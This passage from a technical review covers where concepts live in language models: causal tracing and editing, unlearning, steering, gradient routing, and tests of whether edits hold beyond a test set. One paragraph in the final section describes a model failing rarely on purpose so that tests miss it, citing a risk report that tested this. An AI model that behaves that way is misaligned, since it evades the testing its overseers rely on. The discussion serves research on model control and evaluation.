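so an edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores about 0.99.

Editing success generally did not rise with the tracing effect, as it would if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

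These percentages partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject's name, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

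Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation, which they did not test, is that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Suppose layers 16 to 20 raise the score of "Spain" by 5, and an edit at layer 6 raises the score of "Sweden" by 12. If the scores are otherwise equal, "Sweden" becomes $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, times as probable as "Spain", even though the edit did not change layers 16 to 20. They conclude that causal tracing shows where a representation carries a fact, but not where to change it. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and two older models.

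### When the location helps

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usefulness of a location depends on how researchers find it. Causal tracing measures a component's effect on the final answer, so it may pick out components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. In their clearest test, they trained probes to predict athletes' sports from the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks of those layers to make the models give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

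When Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, models edited in the retrieval layers gave the new answer more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40 percent. They also retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20 percent of the forgotten facts came back after edits to the retrieval layers, compared with up to 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing. The controls included edits to random components with the same number of parameters. Editing the retrieval layers helped much less when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model.

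*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also reports a benefit. Standard unlearning methods, which train a model to forget something, barely changed the parameter vectors found to encode particular concepts, but ablating those vectors directly removed the knowledge.

A search for where a model stores information can fail to help because it finds the wrong place. To rule this out, two studies taught models new information while allowing only chosen weights to change, so the researchers knew where it was. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on facts about fictitious authors that the models were to keep. They then updated only a random 10 percent of the value vectors to teach the models the facts they would later try to erase. To erase them, they changed either the same 10 percent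 or a different random 10 percent. Knowing the right region gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two measures and two models, none of the 16 comparisons had a p-value below 0.3. With five random seeds per condition, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They inserted invented personal data into known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then tested several existing unlearning methods. None concentrated its changes on those weights. In the main test, the AUROC for identifying the weights from their changes was at most 0.515. When the researchers confined a simple unlearning method to the weights that held the data, it erased email addresses about as well as the best existing method, did less damage, and let fewer addresses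 resurface after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method limited resurfacing equally well.

The two studies' results may depend on where the information to be kept was stored. In *LACUNA*, the personal data to be kept was in separate weights, so leaving those weights alone protected it. In the other study, all the weights, including those in the target region, had learned the facts to be kept. Knowing the location may therefore help mainly when the information to be kept is stored elsewhere. But Boglioni and colleagues compared their confined method with methods that also differed in training objective. Applying the same objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the benefit came from the location.

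The choice of model may matter too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less entangled representations consistently lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

### Layers for reading and layers for steering

Steering, which changes activations instead of weights, has the same problem. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a probe exceeded 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect, so probe accuracy did not help in choosing a layer.

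Billa found a better guide by reading off the model's provisional next word after each layer and counting how often it was correct. Across 24 concepts in five models, the highest value of this score correlated with the strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. When Billa used the score to choose a layer in Gemma, steering achieved at least 99.7 percent of the best possible effect for four of five kinds of task, but only 0.1 percent for geography. Every task had a one-token answer, so the method would need adapting for toxicity, which has no single right word.

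*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three multimodal models. The best layer for a probe ranged from 29 to 100 percent of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74 percent. A rule that combined probe accuracy with the number of remaining layers missed the best steering layer by nine layers in one model.

The choice of units within a layer can also matter. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), autoencoder features chosen by their effect on the output steer much better than features chosen by the text that activates them. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering selected activations in Gemma 2 9B gave an average accuracy of 83.96 percent on reasoning and mathematics questions, compared with 79.08 percent when the activations were chosen at random. This is evidence that the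 selection helped for this edit, but a different edit might have worked just as well at the random locations.

### Truthfulness in Alpaca-7B

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this possibility and the assumption that a successful edit reveals a location. They repeated a well-known experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe for each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

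Their first edit was simple. To the output of each selected head $h$, they added the vector

$$\alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

where $u_h$ is the difference-in-means direction from false answers to true ones, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Two fine-tuned GPT models scored the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and Wang and Veitch multiplied the average scores. Without the second score, a model could do well by never committing itself to an answer.

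They applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better than the random sets ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most researchers would have stopped there and reported that truthfulness is located in the 16 selected heads.

But the comparison was biased against the random heads, because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. A head whose activations barely separate true from false answers also yields a noisy direction $u_h$. Editing that head may fail because the direction is bad, even if a better direction exists.

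Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find a good edit for each set of heads. They turned the questions into 6,560 pairs of a true and a false answer, and trained the edit to make the true one more probable relative to the false one, up to a limit. In each layer, the edit added

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads in the layer, $o$ contains the outputs of all its heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. Training set the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. The vector $b_h$ determines what the edit writes through head $h$, and $a \cdot o$ determines how strongly it does so for each token.

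With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the attention output matrices in every layer, which Wang and Veitch treat as the best achievable result. But the same random sets that had looked so poor under the simple edit often did just as well.

Sixteen heads might give an edit enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result for the whole model, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, though with only 24 trials the number could plausibly be from about 70 to 430. An engineer who had tried only one of those five heads could have reported it as the model's single "truthfulness head", with apparently strong evidence.

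These edits are less local than they seem. The vector $a$ reads the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, even when the edit is applied through only one. The selected and random heads both had this advantage, so comparing them is still fair. But the result does not show that one head contains everything needed to control truthfulness.

### The best edit in each region

The right test is to compare the best achievable edit in the proposed region with the best achievable edit in control regions of equal size. If $T(e)$ is the target effect of an edit $e$, $D(e)$ is its off-target effect and $d$ is the most damage the researcher will accept, the score of a region $R$ is

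$$E(R) = \max_{e \text{ in } R,\; D(e) \le d} T(e)$$

The researcher computes this score for $R$ and for control regions $C_1, \dots, C_B$ with the same number and kind of units, preferably from the same layers. If many controls score as high as $R$, a successful edit of $R$ is not evidence that $R$ is special. With 19 controls, $R$ must score higher than all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05.

Nobody can be sure they have found the maximum, so each region should get the same training data and the same tuning effort. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times higher for one head than for all heads, because smaller sets of heads benefited from higher rates. If a control region failed because its learning rate was unsuitable, the proposed region would look better than it is.

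The original 16 heads may still matter for what the model represents, even if they are not special for controlling what it writes. They also kept a slight advantage over random heads on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch accept that the heads may matter for representation but do not regard the difference in scores as rigorous evidence.

The other reply is that an optimised edit may add new behaviour instead of using the model's existing mechanisms. Training on thousands of pairs can make a head send a signal it never sent before, and later layers may respond to it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues showed that something similar can happen with weights. They took a random region that had played no part in storing the unwanted facts and trained it to imitate a model that had never learned them. It reproduced that model's feed-forward outputs about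 as well as the region containing the facts did.

This reply explains why edits at random heads can succeed, but it also weakens the evidence from successful edits at the selected heads, since those heads may have learned new behaviour too. Ablation is better for finding out what the unedited model uses, because it adds no trained signal. Researchers could also train an edit at a random head and then ablate the original 16 heads. If the edit stopped working, but still worked when other sets of 16 were ablated, it probably depended on the original 16.

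### Prompting, fine-tuning and filtering

For an engineer who only wants to change behaviour, beating random regions is not enough. The edit should also compare well with methods that need no location. The simplest is a prompt that asks for the desired behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the aim of making answers express a given concept. Another language model judged how clearly an answer expressed the concept, whether it still addressed the question, and how fluent it was, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Some results for the smaller model on English prompts, all with the same 50 concepts, were:

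| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One standard prompt for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Steering with a learned subspace (LoReFT) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Steering trained to imitate prompting (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
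| Difference-in-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, but it reduced relevance about four times as much as the better prompt did. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics and social bias. In both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompt also had larger combined side effects. The difference between the two prompts shows that a carelessly written prompt is too weak a baseline.

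Other recent comparisons are more mixed. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting was better overall. Steering matched or beat it on broad targets but became much worse as targets became more specific. The methods in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which include A-PSR, compared well with prompting on personas and on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for making models express concepts, but did worse on complex instructions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found prompting strongest on AxBench, but its own steering method was better on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested.

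In most of these tests, the model has to add something to its answers, and removing toxicity may work differently. Prompting also needs a model that follows instructions, so it would be a weak baseline for GPT-2.

An output filter leaves the model alone. A classifier checks each answer, and if it rejects one, the model tries again. Suppose a share $q$ of answers are toxic, and the classifier rejects a share $c$ of the toxic answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The toxic share of the answers that get through is then

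$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

If 10 percent of a model's answers are harmful ($q = 0.10$), and a filter rejects 90 percent of those ($c = 0.90$) and 5 percent of the harmless ones ($f = 0.05$), the harmful share of accepted answers falls to about 1.2 percent, and the model needs about 1.16 attempts per accepted answer. The filter's main off-target effect is that it rejects some harmless answers, and these may be concentrated in certain subjects or dialects. A different classifier should score the results, because the filter has already accepted every answer that remains.

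### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide how to measure the target effect and the off-target effects, and how much damage is acceptable. Count only coherent answers as successes, and keep some texts aside for the final comparison.
2. Test a carefully written prompt, fine-tuning without a chosen region, and an output filter.
3. Train the best edit in each candidate region and in at least 19 control regions of equal size, with the same data and tuning effort.
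4. Vary the strength of every method that allows it, and compare off-target effects at the same target effect.
5. Record the size of each edit, both as the number of units or weights it changes and as the amount by which it shifts the model's activations.

The last step needs care because two edits can shift activations by the same total amount in very different ways. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared autoencoder features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with a direction applied across all layers. At equal total size, the features seemed more efficient, but the direction was more efficient than the features when it was applied only in the same layer.

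The invented figures below compare several ways of halving a model's toxicity:

| Method | Fall in toxicity | Accuracy lost on other tasks | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 35% | 0.5 points | No change to the model |
| Output filter | 50% | 1 point, from rejected answers | No change to the model |
| Fine-tuning without a chosen region | 50% | 2 points | All weights |
| Best edit in the candidate region | 50% | 1.5 points | 1,000 neurons |
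| Best edits in 19 control regions | 50% | 1.4 to 3 points | 1,000 neurons each |

The prompt does not reach the target. The filter does the least damage of the methods that do, so it is the best choice if the engineer controls how people use the model. If other people will run the model themselves, they can leave the filter out, and editing the candidate region is then the best remaining option that the engineer planned in advance. It would still be wrong to call the region's 1,000 neurons the location of toxicity, because at least one random set did slightly better.

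## Training a model so that a concept has a known place

The methods described so far start from a finished model, in which the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary and a concept may be spread over any number of them. Researchers can instead influence a concept's location during training. Some give a model's units positions on a grid and train neighbouring units to behave alike. Others reserve part of the model for a concept and control the training so that what the model learns about the concept ends up there.

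### Models with a spatial layout

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model similar to GPT-2 small in which the units of each layer lie on a grid of 28 by 28. These units are the 784 outputs of an attention or feed-forward layer, just before the model adds them to the residual stream, so they are not neurons in the usual sense. During training, each layer $k$ adds a spatial loss to the ordinary loss for next-token prediction:

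$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 2.5\sum_k \tfrac12\big(1 - \text{corr}(r_k, d_k)\big)$$

For every pair of units, $r_k$ contains the correlation between their activations, and $d_k$ contains the inverse of their distance. A layer's spatial loss is zero if closeness on the grid perfectly predicts similarity, and $\tfrac12$ if closeness and similarity are unrelated. To save computation, the researchers calculated the loss in five small random neighbourhoods of the grid at a time.

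After training, they compared the model's responses to sentences and to strings of non-words, and found several clusters of units that responded more to sentences. Another contrast, between verbs and nouns, also produced clusters. They measured the clustering with Moran's $I$, a statistic from geography. If $x_i$ is how strongly unit $i$ prefers verbs to nouns, $w_{ij}$ is 1 for adjacent units and 0 for all others, and $W$ is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$, then for $N$ units

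$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

The clustering score is close to 1 when neighbours have similar values and close to 0 when the values are scattered at random. TopoLM scored 0.48, and the same model trained without the spatial loss scored 0.11. Human brain scans scored 0.96, but a scanner blurs many neurons together. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the activations in a similar way, TopoLM's score rose to 0.81 and the ordinary model's rose to 0.60, so blurring alone can create much of the apparent clustering.

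This training raised the model's perplexity on new text by 12 percent, from 19.4 to 21.7 (the loss rose from 2.966 to 3.075). Accuracy on a grammar test fell from 0.76 to 0.71, while the score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.68. The paper describes the harm to performance as virtually nil, but the increase in perplexity is not negligible.

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, restricted the connections instead of adding a loss. In an ordinary attention head, each coordinate of a token's query vector is multiplied by the same coordinate of another token's key vector. Topoformer places the coordinates on a grid and matches each key coordinate with a whole neighbourhood of query coordinates. The attention output becomes

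$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QMK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\, W_{\text{local}}$$

where $M$ contains a 1 for each pair of coordinates that are close together and a 0 for all others, and $W_{\text{local}}$ connects only nearby units. In a one-layer model that classified film reviews, units preferring positive or negative reviews formed smooth patches. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.81 with the first restriction and to 0.75 with both. A 16-layer version scored 75.3 on language-understanding tasks, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary model with one attention head per layer and 78.1 for one with several. It had clear patches for contrasts in meaning, such as animate against inanimate, but only weak ones for grammar.

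Smooth patches are weak evidence that a model has a region for a concept. If neighbouring units have similar activations on every text, their average activations will also change by similar amounts between any two groups of texts, even groups chosen at random. When Rathi and colleagues tested the 16-layer Topoformer on verbs and nouns, Moran's $I$ was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, although only 11 percent of the units distinguished verbs from nouns significantly.

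Neither study tested toxic or political text, so neither has shown a cluster for such content. The closest example is the contrast between positive and negative reviews, in a model trained only to tell them apart. A spatial layout also doesn't determine where on the grid a concept will appear, so researchers would still have to search for it with a contrast set.

### Sending chosen data to chosen parameters

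Gradient routing fixes the place before training starts. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes according to what the text contains. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask with 1 for the reserved units and 0 for the others, the layer passes on

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

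The stop function leaves the values unchanged but blocks the gradient. Since $a'$ equals $a$, the prediction is the same as usual, and only the learning changes.

In an experiment on a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues reserved the first coordinate of the residual stream for California. Whenever the next word was "California", gradients in layers 6 to 18 could pass only through that coordinate. After training, adding a number to it made the model write about California. The words most closely aligned with the coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". This effect, which they call absorption, helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means that the labels don't exactly determine what the reserved coordinate contains.

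Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method into selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which also disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets labelled text change some weights outside the reserved part. The newer method masks the gradients of the weights themselves. In every layer, it reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 neurons, and then treats each text according to its label:

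| Training text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as containing the target knowledge | Active | Only the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |
| Labelled as free of it | Set to zero | Only the rest |

When training ends, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

In a toy model with two weights, the score of the correct next word in a biology text is $r + f$, where $f$ is in the reserved part and $r$ is not. The score should be 1, and the weights start at $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$. With the loss $\tfrac12(1-r-f)^2$, the gradient is $-0.4$ for both weights, so one update with a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.2 to any weight that is free to change.

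If the text is labelled as biology, only $f$ changes, to 0.3. Removing $f$ later leaves a score of 0.5, as if the model had never seen the text. If the text is unlabelled, $f$ rises to 0.3 and $r$ to 0.7, so half of what the model learned from it survives the removal. But if earlier labelled texts had already raised $f$ to 0.48, the score would be 0.98 before the update, and the unlabelled text would raise $r$ by only 0.01. Cloud and colleagues explain absorption in essentially this way, saying that the reserved part already predicts such text well and so leaves little error for the other weights to learn from.

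### Removing the reserved part

A part of a model reserved for certain knowledge can hold that knowledge and still be necessary for other things. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so removal alone was not selective. The researchers then briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair it, and then on two virology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. After this training, the loss was still 0.18 higher for virology and 0.03 higher for ordinary text, or about 20 and 3 percent in perplexity. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the method had affected more than those words.

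Selective gradient masking reduces the need for repair, because the model trains on harmless text with the reserved part switched off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested it on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They compared it with data filtering, which removes unwanted articles from the training data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses the results as lost training compute, so a loss of 38 percent means that an ordinary model would perform equally well after 38 percent less training.

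| Knowledge tested | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models used the saved compute on other subjects. The method removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but also removed a lot of related knowledge that the weak filter kept.

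The removed knowledge was slow to return when Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained the models on biology again. The model with its reserved part removed took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model, the same as a strictly filtered model, while a weakly filtered one took 325. A model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted text, took only 50. The model with its reserved part removed may have relearned slowly partly because its general knowledge was weaker. When compared with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early so that their general knowledge matched, the model with its reserved part removed relearned biology faster at first and then at about the same rate, which suggests that part of the removal was shallow.

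Strict masking also made the complete model bad at biology. It performed on that subject as if it had been trained with 85 percent less compute, which defeats the purpose if a developer wants to offer the complete version to medical researchers. With looser masking, the equivalent loss was 30 percent before the reserved part was removed and 88 percent after.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, aimed to get several such versions from one training run. They added a small feed-forward module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, a virology text always activated and updated the virology module, but in the main experiment it updated the shared weights only half the time. Switching a module off gave results close to those of a model trained on data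 with that subject filtered out. This held at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

An experiment with children's stories shows why a filtered model is the right comparison. With the module for one story topic switched off, the model predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61 percent of its training. A model that had never seen such stories matched an ordinary model at 65 percent of its training, because predicting them mostly takes general knowledge of English. The 61 percent figure therefore doesn't show that switching off the module failed to remove the topic.

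### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Instead of controlling which weights a text can change, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, pull a concept's activations towards a direction chosen in advance. For labelled examples, they add a multiple of

$$1 - \hat z \cdot v$$

to the loss, where $\hat z$ is the activation vector scaled to length one and $v$ is the chosen direction. The term is zero when the two coincide. Another term, which applies to all examples, keeps activations from crowding together.

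Fraser and Wielopolski have tested this only on tiny networks with a few hundred weights, which compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. The concept was red, and about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to anchor it to the first of these numbers. Subtracting the red direction from the activations raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the errors for lime, cyan and purple unchanged. However, permanently deleting the weights of that dimension damaged cyan (error 0.34) as much as red (0.33), because the dimension also encoded cyan. They fixed this by first pushing all colours away from the reserved dimension and only later pulling red towards it. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact. These results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, though red ended up in the intended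 place in all 60.

Nobody knows yet whether anchoring works in a language model. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later account of the work, names transformers as the most pressing next step. It raises the possibility that a concept could bypass the anchored place, for example when attention brings in information from another token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a related design for language models, in which each concept's direction is a parameter that the model uses to make predictions. Steering can use that parameter directly instead of estimating a direction from activations, but the model could still represent the concept somewhere else as well.

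### What settles outside the reserved place

Strict gradient masking prevents labelled texts from changing any weights outside the reserved part of the model. Researchers therefore know that whatever the model learned from those texts is stored in that part, which they could not establish by searching a finished model. They have no such guarantee for unlabelled texts.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured how much of a concept leaks outside its assigned place. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, and left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the part assigned to Spanish, the remaining model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text had leaked. The share was larger in smaller models.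 Spanish is an easy case, though, because its vocabulary distinguishes it from English even without a label.

Leakage seems to be greater when subjects overlap. Roland and colleagues repeated their test on the four technical subjects with only half of the training data labelled. With the modules switched off, the model still predicted texts on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training. Filtering worked much less well because it can only leave out labelled texts. The model trained on filtered data predicted texts on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training.

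Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge already in a model. They added eight new experts to each layer of three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The new experts began as copies of the experts that the model used more for hazardous biology texts than for ordinary texts. In further training, the hazardous texts could change only the new experts, and the ordinary texts could change only the old ones.

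The results for Qwen3.5 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25 percent, were:

| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts trained, then removed | 62.9% |
| The same, after RMU on the remaining experts | 32.4% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% |

The last row shows that the new experts could restore nearly all of the ability. Much of it was also located elsewhere, since about two thirds of the original score above chance remained without them (second row). In another of the models, removing the same number of random experts had almost no effect, so the effect was specific to the new experts. Removing the new experts and applying RMU also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad knowledge test from 82.4 to 77.2 percent, with most of the drop in subjects close to biology.

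Jin and colleagues report that the removal survives later training, but how well it survives depends on whether the new experts are removed before or after that training. When they trained the complete model on general instructions and removed the new experts afterwards, the score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. When they gave the same training to the version without the new experts, which is the version the public can download, the score rose to 63.0 percent, even though the training data contained no life-science examples.

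None of these studies reserved a place for toxic or political content, and doing so would probably be harder than it is for Spanish. The labels would have the same confounds as a contrast set, such as swearing. If the labels covered all political texts, removing the reserved part would erase knowledge of elections as well as any partisan slant.

A reserved place is also unnecessary if the only aim is to make a model slow to relearn something. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to predict such texts badly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. But this method produces only one version of the model, so a developer who wants to give the medical knowledge only to doctors would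 still need a part that can be switched on and off.

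## Checking whether control holds beyond the test

The engineer who switched off a hundred neurons measured a third less toxicity, but only on the prompts in one test. A claim to control toxicity also covers the other prompts that users will type, including kinds of input that nobody has tried.

An average drop in toxic output can hide large differences between kinds of input. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the inputs and leads to toxic output at a rate $r_k$, the overall rate is $\sum_k w_k r_k$. Suppose an edit lowers the rate from 20 to 2 percent on nine tenths of the test prompts and leaves it at 60 percent on the rest. The average falls from 24 to 7.8 percent, a reduction of about two thirds. If the kind of prompt that the edit doesn't affect makes up half of the inputs in use, the edited model's overall rate there is 31 percent, which is higher than the unedited model's 24 percent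 in the test.

### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose the engineer finds no toxic output at all in 3,000 independent samples. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

A model with a toxic rate of 0.1 percent would therefore pass the test about one time in twenty. The engineer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 toxic outputs in a million. In general, $n$ outputs without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million clean outputs.

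The samples have to be independent, and repeated continuations of one prompt are not. With 25 continuations per prompt, as in Gehman and colleagues' tests, 3,000 outputs come from only 120 prompts. If each prompt either always or never leads to toxic text, the engineer has effectively tested 120 cases, and the limit rises to about 2.5 percent. If the classifier misses a fifth of toxic outputs, the limit for 3,000 independent samples rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent.

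The limit also holds only for inputs like those sampled. If the samples are all single questions in English, the rate could be above the limit in Spanish or at the end of a long conversation.

A model might even fail rarely on purpose, so that tests miss it. A model that fails once in 100,000 outputs has a 97 percent chance of passing a test of 3,000, but will fail about ten times in a million. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to avoid detection in testing but still do so at least once in a larger deployment. The company had little confidence in the results because it had clearly not drawn out the model's full ability at the task.

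The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks by users, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random and needs only one that works. Developers can ask skilled people to search for such inputs, but an unsuccessful search only shows that those people found nothing in the time they had.

### Compensation within the same run

In the earlier example of units A and B, both units always produced the output, so removing one changed nothing. In a language model, B can also start doing more once A is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late feed-forward blocks normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely next word. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off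 random units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces self-repair to particular attention heads. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", three heads of GPT-2 small copy the name "Anna" to the output. If a later component $c$ adds $x_c$ to the score of the right name in a normal run and $y_c$ after the removal of the three heads, its share of the self-repair is

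$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the later components. Suppose the three heads add 3 points to the score. After their removal, one later head goes from −1.5 to −0.5, and the others together add 1 point more than before. The score then falls by only 1 point instead of 3, and the first of these later heads accounts for half of the repair. In GPT-2 small, two heads that normally hold the right name back accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. With the copying heads gone, they had less to hold back. Other heads had little effect in the normal run and began to promote the name only after the ablation.

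*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the measurement from one kind of sentence to ordinary training text. It replaced each head's output with the same head's output on other text and looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but its extent varied between heads.

After an engineer edits a model to reduce toxicity, its remaining components may compensate for the change, which is called self-repair. A toxicity score measured after the edit includes any compensation on the test prompts, but the compensation may be stronger on other inputs. For instance, a component that usually suppresses insults could stop doing so once the units that promote them are removed.

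### Concepts that return after retraining

Developers often train a model further after they have edited it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what such training does to a removed concept. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. For the concept of location names, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between words with that label and other words. They set the weights of the top half of the ranking to zero, retrained the models on the same task, and searched again for location neurons at intervals. The table gives the F1 score for all kinds of names, averaged over three runs, with one epoch being one pass through the training data:

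| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

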